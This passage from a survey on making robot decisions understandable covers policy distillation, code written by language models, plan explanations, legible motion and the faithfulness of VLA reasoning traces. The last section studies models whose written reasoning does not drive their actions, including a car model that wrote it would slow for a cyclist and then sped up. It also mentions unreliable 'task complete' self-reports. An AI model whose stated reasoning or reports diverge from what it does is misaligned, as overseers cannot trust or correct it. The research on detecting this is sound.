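In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared roughly 40,000 small policies, also without human readers. As stand-ins for readability, they measured how long each policy took to compute one action and how long its code was when written out in full. Trees computed an action faster, but a small network's code could be shorter than a tree's. The best compromise between readability and score was a tree for Pong and a small network for a lunar landing. None of the small policies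 mastered Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers, far fewer than a single camera image contains.

Trees can also strain hardware, because their output jumps from one fixed value to another when a reading crosses a threshold. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a readable tree, at most seven comparisons deep, that kept a simulated pendulum upright but sent commands so jerky that they could wear out a real machine.

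In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied decision trees to real robots by using the tree only to select skills. A network turns each camera image into scores for named conditions, such as whether a door is open. The tree uses these scores to select a skill, and a separate policy performs the movement. On four long tasks, including heating bread and brewing coffee, ConceptTree had the best overall completion rates of the methods they compared. When the tree chose wrongly, they could sometimes trace the error to one score and fix the decision by changing that score, without retraining. But the tree doesn't show why the network gave a closed door a high score for "open", or why the arm moved as it did.

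### Robot programs written by language models

Language models can write control programs. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a model write a Pong player in Python, watch the result and revise the code. An early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, and halved how far the paddle could be from the target before it moved. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Anyone who reads both versions can see what changed and why it helped.

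Readable revisions are not always improvements. Across the Atari games that Ahmed and colleagues tested, every revision ran without crashing, but 72% of the games ended with a score below the best reached earlier in the run. Engineers therefore still need to test a program that seems sensible when they read it.

Code for walking robots is less readable. There, the language model writes a list of features, such as a joint's speed or a wave that sets the rhythm of the steps, and a search procedure finds the numbers that convert them into motor commands:

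commands = W × features

People can look up what each feature means, but W is a grid of fitted numbers. With six motors and 20 features, W would contain 120 numbers, and a person would struggle to predict a stumble from them.

Language models now write programs for physical robots too. *CaP-X* (2026) reports near human-level reliability on several manipulation tasks, in simulation and on real machines, with programs that combine ready-made perception and control functions. For robot B, part of such a program might be:

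```
if is_blocked(corridor):
    route = plan_detour()
```

These lines make B's decision readable, but if `is_blocked` runs a neural network, B's perception is still as opaque as it was under the written rule about blocked corridors. The code helps engineers locate a mistake, because they can log the value `is_blocked` returned, or replace that value with the correct one and rerun the program.

People can read how a robot perceives its surroundings only if that step is also written as readable code. The coding agent in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) writes control code and additional perception code. A function that measures the area of a red patch would be easy to check, though it might fail if the lens were dusty.

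A program's report of its own success also depends on perception. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of 25 manipulation tasks, coding agents interpret the camera images themselves. A hidden checker scores the physical result, and the benchmark separately analyses the agents' judgments about whether they have finished. An operator should likewise not assume that a line such as "task complete" means the task succeeded.

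### Asking a planner "why this and not that?"

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions in advance. Engineers give it facts about the starting situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions with their conditions, effects and costs, and it searches for the cheapest sequence that reaches the goal. Suppose B has to photograph a plant room, and there are three ways to get there:

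| Route | Operator's map | B's map |
|---|---|---|
| West corridor | 40 seconds | Blocked by rubble |
| Gap in a collapsed wall | No way through | 60 seconds |
| East corridor | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |

B's planner chooses the gap, and the operator asks why B isn't using the east corridor. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question like this into an extra constraint. The planner has to find the best plan that uses the east corridor, and software compares that plan with the original. In this case, the east corridor would take 30 seconds longer. The comparison is faithful to the planner's model because the planner computed both plans.

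*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) recruited 100 people online to rate seven explanations for each robot route on how well they understood each one and how much they trusted it to be correct. These ratings measure people's impressions of the explanations, so they don't show whether people could predict the robot's next route.

The comparison also uses B's map, which differs from the operator's. If she asks about the west corridor, the planner finds no possible plan. On her map that corridor is clear and takes 40 seconds, so the answer looks like a fault.

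### Finding the facts that the operator lacks

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the robot. Hellström and Bensch gave no unit for the mismatch between a robot's state and a person's model of it. In planning, the robot's model and the person's model are both lists of facts, so software can measure the mismatch by counting the facts that differ.

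Let M_R be the robot's model, m_R the person's model of the robot and its task, and π* the cheapest plan in M_R. A complete explanation is a set of facts E, all taken from M_R, for which

C(π*, m_R + E) = C*(m_R + E)

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the person's corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. If they are equal, the person has no reason to expect a better plan. The method looks for the smallest E that makes them equal by starting from the person's model and trying single corrections, then larger sets.

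For B, the search goes like this:

- With no correction, the operator's best route is the west corridor, at 40 seconds.
- If B reports only that the west corridor is blocked, her best route becomes the east corridor, at 90 seconds.
- If B reports only the gap, her best route is still the west corridor.
- If B reports both, her best route is the gap, at 60 seconds, which is B's plan.

B therefore sends two facts, "west corridor blocked" and "gap open in the collapsed wall". If the maps also disagree about a dozen doors on another floor, B doesn't mention them. The facts can be about abilities as well as maps. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm before it drives or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this will wonder why the robot's plan includes an arm movement that seems unnecessary, and telling them about the risk of toppling explains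 it.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue task. They first asked people to play the robot and explain its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 people with no limit on the length of their explanations marked every difference. Most of the 10 asked to use as little information as possible chose the smallest complete set of corrections, much as the algorithm does.

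In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They won points for correct judgments and lost points for wrong ones, with a small deduction for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases, and most participants said they had come to trust the robot more. But the experiment compared different kinds of explanation with each other, rather than with no explanation. It also included no impossible plans, so it couldn't test whether explanations help people notice when a robot is about to fail.

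### Choosing the plan that people expect

A robot can also avoid surprising people by changing its plan. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes explicable planning, in which the robot accepts a less efficient plan because it is closer to what a person expects. After a software update, for example, B might keep using the routes the operator is used to, even though faster ones are now available.

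Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their planner chooses a plan π and a set of facts E that together minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R))

where |E| is the number of facts, and the brackets contain the extra cost of π compared with the robot's cheapest plan. The plan must also be the best one in the person's corrected model. The designer sets α, which determines how much delay is worth accepting to avoid sending one more fact.

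B can send two facts and take the gap, or send only the fact about the rubble and take the east corridor, which the operator will then expect. The gap scores 2 + α × 0 = 2, and the east corridor scores 1 + α × 30. If α is 0.02, the east corridor scores 1.6, which is lower, so B takes it. If α is 0.05, it scores 2.5 and B takes the gap. The two are equal at α = 1/30, where sending one fewer fact exactly offsets the 30 seconds that the longer route adds. B has to send at least one fact, because the route the operator originally expects is impossible.

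In the mock search-and-rescue task, avoiding explanations altogether nearly tripled the average plan cost. The robot's best plans averaged 5.5 units and required explaining 2.5 facts, compromise plans averaged 8.5 units and required explaining one, and fully expected plans averaged 16 units and required explaining none. Participants asked for fewer explanations when the robot followed an expected plan, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining requests partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route on a map.

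A plan that people expect can also be more dangerous. In a demonstration with a Fetch robot, the plan that needed the least explanation had the robot clear rubble from a passage, while the lowest-cost plan used an opening left by a collapsed wall. In a damaged building, moving rubble could bring down more of the ceiling. The formula accounts for this risk only if the designer has included it in the action's cost.

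### Where these methods fail

Model reconciliation depends on knowing what the person believes, and the 2017 method assumes that the robot has this information. Suppose A reported an hour ago that the south stairs had collapsed, and B assumes that the operator read the report. She missed it and thinks the stairs offer a 50-second route. After B sends its two facts, its 60-second plan still looks like a mistake to her, and B has no indication that the explanation failed. A larger set of facts can keep an explanation valid despite remaining differences between her beliefs and B's information, but it takes longer to find and read.

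The robot's model can be wrong too. If the "rubble" in the west corridor is actually a plastic sheet, a successful explanation persuades the operator to share B's error. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a conversation in which either side can correct the other, since neither is likely to start with complete knowledge. To correct the robot, the operator would need some evidence of her own, such as A's camera image. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that a planner allowed to use false facts could make a plan look better than it is.

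Even a correct minimal explanation may not suit its reader. Several sets of facts can be equally small, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value them differently. The facts also need names that people recognise. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that the robot stores an object under a name like "green mug" rather than "object blob", and giving objects such names again depends on perception.

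Computing time is another limit. In one of the 2017 block-stacking tests, the search for the smallest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three facts and 6,850 seconds, almost two hours, when they differed in ten. Shortcuts and faster computers help, but the time grows exponentially with the number of differences, and B's operator has only twenty seconds. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that when plans combine separate steps with continuously changing quantities, such as battery charge, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. It questions whether an explanation for such robots should have to prove that a plan is the best.

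If B runs on a VLA without a separate planner, there is no list of facts to compare with the operator's and nowhere to add the constraint "use the east corridor". Engineers can give the VLA that instruction in a simulator and watch the result, but this won't explain why it chose the gap. They can also train the VLA to write a plan before B moves, but the plan may not determine the movement. A survivor in the hallway can't read a plan and has to work out where B is going from the way it moves.

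## Movement that reveals what a robot intends

Suppose robot B has two doorways ahead of it, one on the left of the hallway and one on the right. If B drives straight for the right doorway, its path at first looks almost the same as a path to the left one. If B swings out to the right first, it travels further, but the survivor can tell sooner which doorway it is heading for.

### Legibility and predictability

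In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legibility from predictability, which roboticists had often treated as the same property. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. Predictability is how closely the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Explicable planning applies predictability to whole plans.

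Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the two properties to handwriting. People write their diaries in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect. Careful lettering would be easier to read but more surprising.

A direct path can be both legible and predictable if only one goal fits it. The two properties conflict when several goals lie in nearly the same direction. The operator can see B's destination on her screen, so she would expect the direct path and might mistake a wide swing for a steering fault. The swing would help the survivor more, who doesn't know the destination, but B can only take one path.

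### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. In their model, every path has a cost. They usually calculate it from the square of the robot's speed, which makes a straight line at constant speed the cheapest path. Partway through a movement, the extra cost that the path so far implies for a goal G is

extra(G) = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

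The observer's belief in G is then

P(G | path so far) = P(G) · exp(−extra(G)) / Z

where P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved, and Z is the sum of the same expression over all the goals, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The less extra cost the path implies for a goal, the more probable that goal is.

Suppose B is heading for the right doorway, and the survivor initially considers both doorways equally likely:

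| Path so far | Extra cost, right doorway | Extra cost, left doorway | Belief in right doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Curved | 0.3 | 1.5 | 76.9% |

For the direct path, exp(−0.1) / (exp(−0.1) + exp(−0.2)) is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.819), or 0.525. The curve is a less efficient way to reach the right doorway, but it would be far less efficient for reaching the left one. Only the difference between these two inefficiencies affects the survivor's belief.

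A legibility score for the whole movement averages the observer's belief in the true goal G*, giving more weight to earlier moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the duration of the movement. If the movement lasts ten seconds, the belief after one second counts nine times as much as the belief after nine seconds. Almost any path makes the goal obvious by the end, when the information is least useful.

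To generate a legible movement, software starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. The exaggeration follows from the formula, so nobody has to program it. The closer together the goals are, the more the path must bend. With three doorways in a row, though, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since any curve would suggest one of its neighbours. The software may also steer the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect to show which of two goals it is heading for, which could be dangerous beside unstable rubble.

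Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model online with 432 people, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reach for one of two objects. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 on a score that combines speed and accuracy in identifying the goal, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guesses would average about 2.5.

The model did worse at describing what people expected of HERB. Viewers did not find its direct reach more predictable than its curved one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each imagined a different movement. One expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The percentages in the doorway example therefore depend on a guess about what the survivor considers efficient for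 a machine like B.

### When exaggeration becomes confusing

In a scene with two goals, the formula always gives a wider curve a higher score. A survivor who saw B veer towards a wall would eventually stop comparing doorways and suspect that B was broken. The model can't represent this suspicion, because it divides all the observer's belief among the listed goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), therefore limited the cost of the whole path:

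C(path) ≤ β

The paths within this limit form the trust region, so named because the observer model can be trusted only there. A larger β lets the robot move further from the direct path and exaggerate its motion more.

An online experiment to find a good limit had 320 participants, and 297 responses were analysed. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. The dot took either the most predictable path or the most legible path within a limit of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. Every limit from 20 upwards gave significantly better scores than the predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40.

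Scores levelled off at higher limits, rather than falling as Dragan and Srinivasa had expected. At a limit of 320, people tended either to guess near the start or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the path was confusing. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were most confident and accurate when the limit was 40. People who saw the path for 320 believed more strongly than those who saw the path for 40 that the dot was heading for neither goal.

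A designer can't just copy the value of 40, because the cost depends on the distances and speeds in the scene. But the study suggests that designers have to find the right amount of exaggeration by testing with people, since the legibility score keeps rising after people have stopped benefiting.

### Does earlier recognition help people act?

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour. When the cups were close together, legible movement reduced the time people took to identify the right cup by 33% compared with predictable movement.

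The total time for the order did not fall significantly. Some participants identified the cup sooner but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. They also tended to rate the legible movement as closer to what they had expected. But in a follow-up, 16 people who only watched videos picked the direct movement as the expected one in about 70% of their choices. So predictability ratings given after a shared task may mostly reflect how easy the robot was to work with.

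People who supervise a robot also have to decide whether to intervene. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it onto the right course when necessary. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the others.

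Wang and colleagues found that people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. They had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so its supervisors may have grown tired of correcting it. Legible movement can reveal a mistake early, but people may still not correct it.

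### Shared control of a robot arm

A robot can also use movement to show what it has inferred about a person's goal. Someone with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while software infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. If they want a tissue and there is a cup nearby, moving straight towards the tissue looks much like moving straight towards the cup, so they can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick.

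Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legibility to this problem. The user may push the joystick at any moment, so the software can't plan a whole path in advance. It scores one small movement a at a time:

L(a) = log π(a | inferred goal) − log π(a | most easily confused other goal)

Here π(a | goal) is the probability that a person pursuing that goal would make movement a. A score of zero means the movement fits both goals equally well. The robot chooses the movement that maximizes λL(a) plus a term for getting close to the goal. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary assistance. The user's share of control starts at 60% and falls towards 20% as the software becomes more confident and the arm gets closer. If the user releases the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

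In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. The software paused halfway, and they had to say which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance they were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. They were right 96% of the time with moderate legibility and 99% with strong legibility. Both legible settings also reduced the effort people put into the joystick. Strong legibility did not improve their ratings of the collaboration further, and some people found it too assertive.

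Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their effort by 27% but increased the average time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds (12%). A user who tires easily may accept an extra second, but the delay could matter more to someone in the path of a moving robot. For safety, Liu and colleagues did not pause the real arm to ask questions, so this experiment shows that people pushed less, but not that they knew which box the arm was approaching.

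Neither experiment tested what happens when the software is confident but wrong. Legible movement should expose the mistake sooner, but by then the robot may have up to 80% of the control. The software also learns from the user's pushes, so it might correct the mistake, but the user might have to struggle against the arm first.

### Destination or passing side?

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor may not care where it is ultimately going, but they need to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared the two kinds of information in a laboratory hallway 2 metres wide. As part of a mock inspection, 45 people walked back and forth placing stickers at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way at 0.33 metres per second. Each person encountered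 five versions of its control software:

| Version | Behaviour | Competence rating (1–9) | Seconds of early clearance | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | Exaggerates the passing side that is emerging from both movements | 5.75 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive side | Signals the side the person seems less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed side | Signals a side chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 18% |
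| No signal | Heads for its destination and avoids collisions | 5.05 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Destination | Signals which end of the hallway it is heading for | 4.62 | 0.08 | 9% |

Early clearance is how long before their closest approach the robot and the person were on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. People changed speed less abruptly with the three versions that signalled a side than with the other two. They said the destination version ignored where they were.

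In the destination version, the robot's movement added little information, because people could already see that it was driving to the other end of the hallway. The most efficient path was also the most legible one, so the robot mostly stayed near the middle. This is a fair test of the original formula in a corridor, but it doesn't show that signalling a destination is useless where a robot could turn off through several doors.

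It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from communication. A robot that moves aside early makes room for people even if they infer nothing from its movement, which alone would increase early clearance. When Goyal and colleagues asked whether people could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. Social convention doesn't fully explain the results either, because the fixed-side version departed from the usual passing side in about half its encounters yet did better on early clearance than the versions with no side signal.

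In the second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered Social Momentum, the adaptive version and the version with no signal. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost in the observer model by a number λ. After the curved path in the doorway example, setting λ to 3 reduces the survivor's belief in the right doorway from 77% to 60%, so a distracted person would need a larger curve to become equally confident.

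The distracted walkers' ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly, but their movement did. Early clearance was 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive version and 0.81 with no signal. Walkers also changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the version with no signal. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible movement would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that distraction changed its effect. The attentive group's data came from the first study. The robot was also slow enough that people could safely look at their phones, and a faster one would leave them less time to recover from a mistake.

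### Adjustable legibility in learned policies

Learned policies can produce legible movements too. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement that resembles its training demonstrations. Engineers can influence the result by giving the network extra information at each step, such as how legible the movement should be.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, made the legibility of a robot's motion adjustable. They generated many curved paths, scored each by how clearly its early positions indicated the goal, and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They then trained one network to generate a path for any requested value and another to turn that path into robot actions. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the calculated legibility changed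 smoothly with the requested value. The score uses positions but ignores speed, so it would not reflect a robot's hesitation halfway through a movement.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that exaggerates its movements only when the scene is ambiguous. The method leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The software draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves in the legible style. Otherwise, it moves in the efficient one.

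They compared this method with an earlier diffusion method that always exaggerates, using a score that rewards distance from the wrong goal in ambiguous scenes and short paths in clear ones. On a simulated reaching task, the new method scored 0.58 in ambiguous scenes and 0.74 in clear ones, while the earlier method scored 0.61 and 0.43. Both methods reached the goal more than 98% of the time. On a real arm, the new method took an average of 5 seconds to compute a movement, which would be too slow for B to respond to a survivor who steps into its path.

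Neither diffusion paper tested whether people could identify the robot's goal sooner, and both leave human tests to future work. Their scores measure the shape of the path, and Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments showed that a calculated score can keep rising after people stop benefiting.

### Viewpoint and the list of possible goals

A curve that is obvious on the operator's floor plan may be barely visible to the survivor. If two doorways are almost in line from where she stands, a movement that shows on the map which one B is heading for may look to her like a small change in B's distance. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) compared different methods and found that the observer's viewing angle affects how legible a movement seems. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes one remedy, which is to project the path and the goals into the observer's view before calculating legibility. This also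 lets the software account for objects that block the view.

People may also miss part of the movement. The original score gives the most weight to the beginning of the movement, so B might make its informative swing before it comes round the corner and then approach the survivor in a straight line. *Legibot* (2024) does not count the parts of a path outside the observer's field of view and encourages the robot to stay within it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several observers who each see a different part of the path, including hostile ones from whom the robot should hide its goal. All these methods require the robot to know, or guess, where people are and what they can see.

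The observer's expectations matter as much as their viewpoint. If the survivor initially thinks B is three times as likely to be heading for the left doorway, the curved path raises her belief in the right one only to about 53%, rather than 77%. B could allow for this if it knew what she expected, but her expectations may be based on information that B's software doesn't have.

The list of goals can also be incomplete. Suppose the survivor stands by the right-hand wall and thinks B may be coming to rescue her. B's software includes only the doorways as goals, so it still estimates that she is 77% sure B is heading for the right-hand one. If the curved path has an extra cost of 0.2 as a route to her, and she considers all three goals equally likely at first, she gives the right-hand doorway a probability of only 42% and herself 46%. She might then step towards B, into its path. A wider curve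 to the right could make the misunderstanding worse, but a spoken message such as "going to the storeroom" could correct it.

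## Written reasoning before a robot acts

To announce "going to the storeroom", B needs software that can put its destination into words. A VLA can do this if developers train it to write a reasoning trace, which is text about the scene and the plan, before it outputs an action. B's trace might read: "Rubble blocks the corridor beyond the storeroom. The storeroom door is on the right. Turn right." The operator could read that in a few seconds and compare it with A's camera image.

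### From text to movement

A reasoning VLA writes its trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the camera images, the instruction and the tokens before it. When the trace is complete, the model uses the images, the instruction and the trace to produce a movement. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, write this as

P(A, R | V, L) = P(R | V, L) × P(A | V, L, R)

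where V stands for the images, L for the instruction, R for the trace and A for the action. The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the probability that it takes a particular action after writing it.

The images and the instruction also appear in the second factor, so the network can choose an action from them and ignore the trace. Suppose two policies reach a dark, blocked corridor and both write "Corridor blocked, so stop". Before they move, an engineer swaps the text for "Corridor clear, so continue":

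| Trace | Policy that uses the trace | Policy that bypasses the trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Corridor blocked, so stop" | Stops 95% of the time | Stops 95% of the time |
| "Corridor clear, so continue" | Stops 5% of the time | Stops 95% of the time |

Without the swap, nobody could tell the two policies apart. The policy that bypasses its reasoning trace might be responding to the darkness instead. Its trace would then be no more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, even though the model wrote it before acting.

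B can't act on the text alone. "Turn right" doesn't give the position of the door frame, so B also has to steer by its camera. For oversight, the important question is whether B's choice of door depends on the text.

### Embodied Chain-of-Thought

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Its model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step and names a movement such as "move left". It then writes the position of the robot's gripper in the image and the coordinates of a box around each object. Having to write these coordinates makes the model connect its plan to what the camera shows.

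The training data consisted of 60,000 demonstrations by people steering a robot arm, without explanations. Zawalski and colleagues used other software to add them. An object detector found the objects, a program worked out the direction of each movement from the next four time steps, and Google's Gemini wrote a plan and reasons that fit the movements. Gemini was inferring the reasons for movements that a person had already made. A model trained on such text learns to write plausible reasons, but the data doesn't guarantee that it will act on them.

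The traces improved performance. On a real robot arm, a VLA trained without them succeeded in 44% of attempts from a familiar camera angle and 30% from an unfamiliar one. One trained with them succeeded in 66% and 64%. The traces also helped diagnose errors. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its trace showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could still write one plan and carry out another, although they found that traces and actions often matched.

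People could also correct the robot through its trace. On the hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time on its own and 80% of the time when a person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to include the remark, and the robot used the new version for the next five steps. Two VLAs that don't write traces gained less from the same kind of help, which they received through their instructions.

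Part of the improvement came from the person, who could see where the screwdriver was. But the robot had to use the rewritten text to benefit from what the person saw, and a plausible trace alone would not show that the robot uses its written reasoning.

### Truth, cause and correction

Someone who relies on a trace needs to ask three things:

- Is the trace true of the scene?
- Does it cause the action?
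- Does correcting it improve the result?

The answers can differ. B's trace may correctly report rubble even though B stops because of the darkness. Or B may overlook the rubble, write "corridor clear" and drive in because of what it wrote. The second trace is false, but it gives the operator a chance to spot the mistake and correct it before B moves. The correction might still not help, because B could turn towards the right door and get stuck on the frame.

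Some of the clearest evidence comes from self-driving cars. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a model in NVIDIA's Alpamayo family that writes a short reason for a manoeuvre and then predicts the car's path. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, compared three driving models by checking whether their written reasoning traces matched their actions, and by changing the traces to see whether the driving changed. ORION's traces matched its actions best but had no effect on them, while Alpamayo 1.5's traces matched less well but strongly influenced its driving. Comparing only the text with the behaviour would therefore have made ORION's explanations seem more trustworthy.

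### Testing faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turned the idea of a faithful trace into a formal condition. They divide a driving model's trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane". In a faithful model, each stage would depend only on the one before it:

P(path, trace | image) = P(description | image) × P(justification | description) × P(manoeuvre | justification) × P(path | manoeuvre)

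The condition that the image can influence the path only through the text is better understood as an ideal in which the text contains everything relevant to the decision. No usable car could meet it literally, because "keep lane" doesn't specify how sharply the lane bends.

An engineer can check for it directly with an intervention test, overwriting one stage of the trace and observing whether everything after that stage changes to match. If the engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's path has to turn right, even though the image originally led the model to keep its lane. Foutter and colleagues consider this test generally impractical as a direct training target, so they also propose a weaker test that needs only the traces and paths a model normally produces.

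This consistency test checks five pairs:

- image and description
- description and justification
- justification and manoeuvre
- manoeuvre and path
- justification and path

A trace passes only if all five pairs agree. A faithful model would always pass, but a policy that stops because of the darkness and writes a coherent account of the rubble might pass too.

Before using the test, Foutter and colleagues examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning. On 200 driving samples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good results. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The later version often predicted a better path even when its trace was no better or was worse. The link between the quality of the text and the quality of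 the driving was weak and inconclusive.

This is a reason to suspect that the model bypassed its text, but doesn't prove it. Reinforcement learning could also have taught the model to carry out the same written manoeuvre more accurately. Only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations.

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train a driving model to be more consistent. Gemini labelled pairs from many traces as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 traces, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the pair. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to imitate these labels, and used its scores as part of the reward. The driving model trained on scenes from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

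| Reward during training | Traces that passed all five checks | Path error compared with path-only training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | +47% |
| Accurate path only | 43.4% | 0 |
| Agreement with an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | +3% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | +4% |

Pinocchio made the traces considerably more consistent and reduced accuracy slightly, but almost four in ten traces still failed at least one check. The training rewarded the model for satisfying an imitation of Gemini, which also graded the final traces, so some of the gain may not reflect what people would call consistent.

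A harder test used 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to include a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The model trained with Pinocchio both recognised the hazard and changed its path accordingly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is 1.6 times as often, but only about five scenes compared with three. In one scene, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

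### Four combinations of instruction and trace

Experiments with robot arms have intervened on traces more directly. Many used DeepThinkVLA, a model that Yin and colleagues built for tabletop tasks. They found that its traces made little difference at first. After training only on example traces, the model's success rate fell by 32.0 points when they changed how the robot's actions played out in the simulator, about as much as the 31.6 points lost by a model with no written reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded completed tasks reduced the drop to 24.4 points, and hiding the trace from the trained model increased it to 27.7. So 3.3 of the 7.6 points gained through reinforcement learning depended on the text being there.

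Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a much larger effect with the same model. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in one kitchen scene, so the image can't reveal which task the operator wants. Then they swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both. "Turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. Each combination ran for 600 attempts:

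| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two combinations have the same wrong instruction, but success was 47.8 percentage points higher with the correct trace. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. Because replacing the text changed the results, the text must have done more than repeat what the network had already taken from the image.

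The recovery still left a gap of 38 points compared with the unaltered model, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have kept influencing the arm directly, or the two conflicting texts may have disrupted the policy. The way they inserted the trace may also have had an effect. Their experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that an operator can't count on a corrected trace to override a bad instruction.

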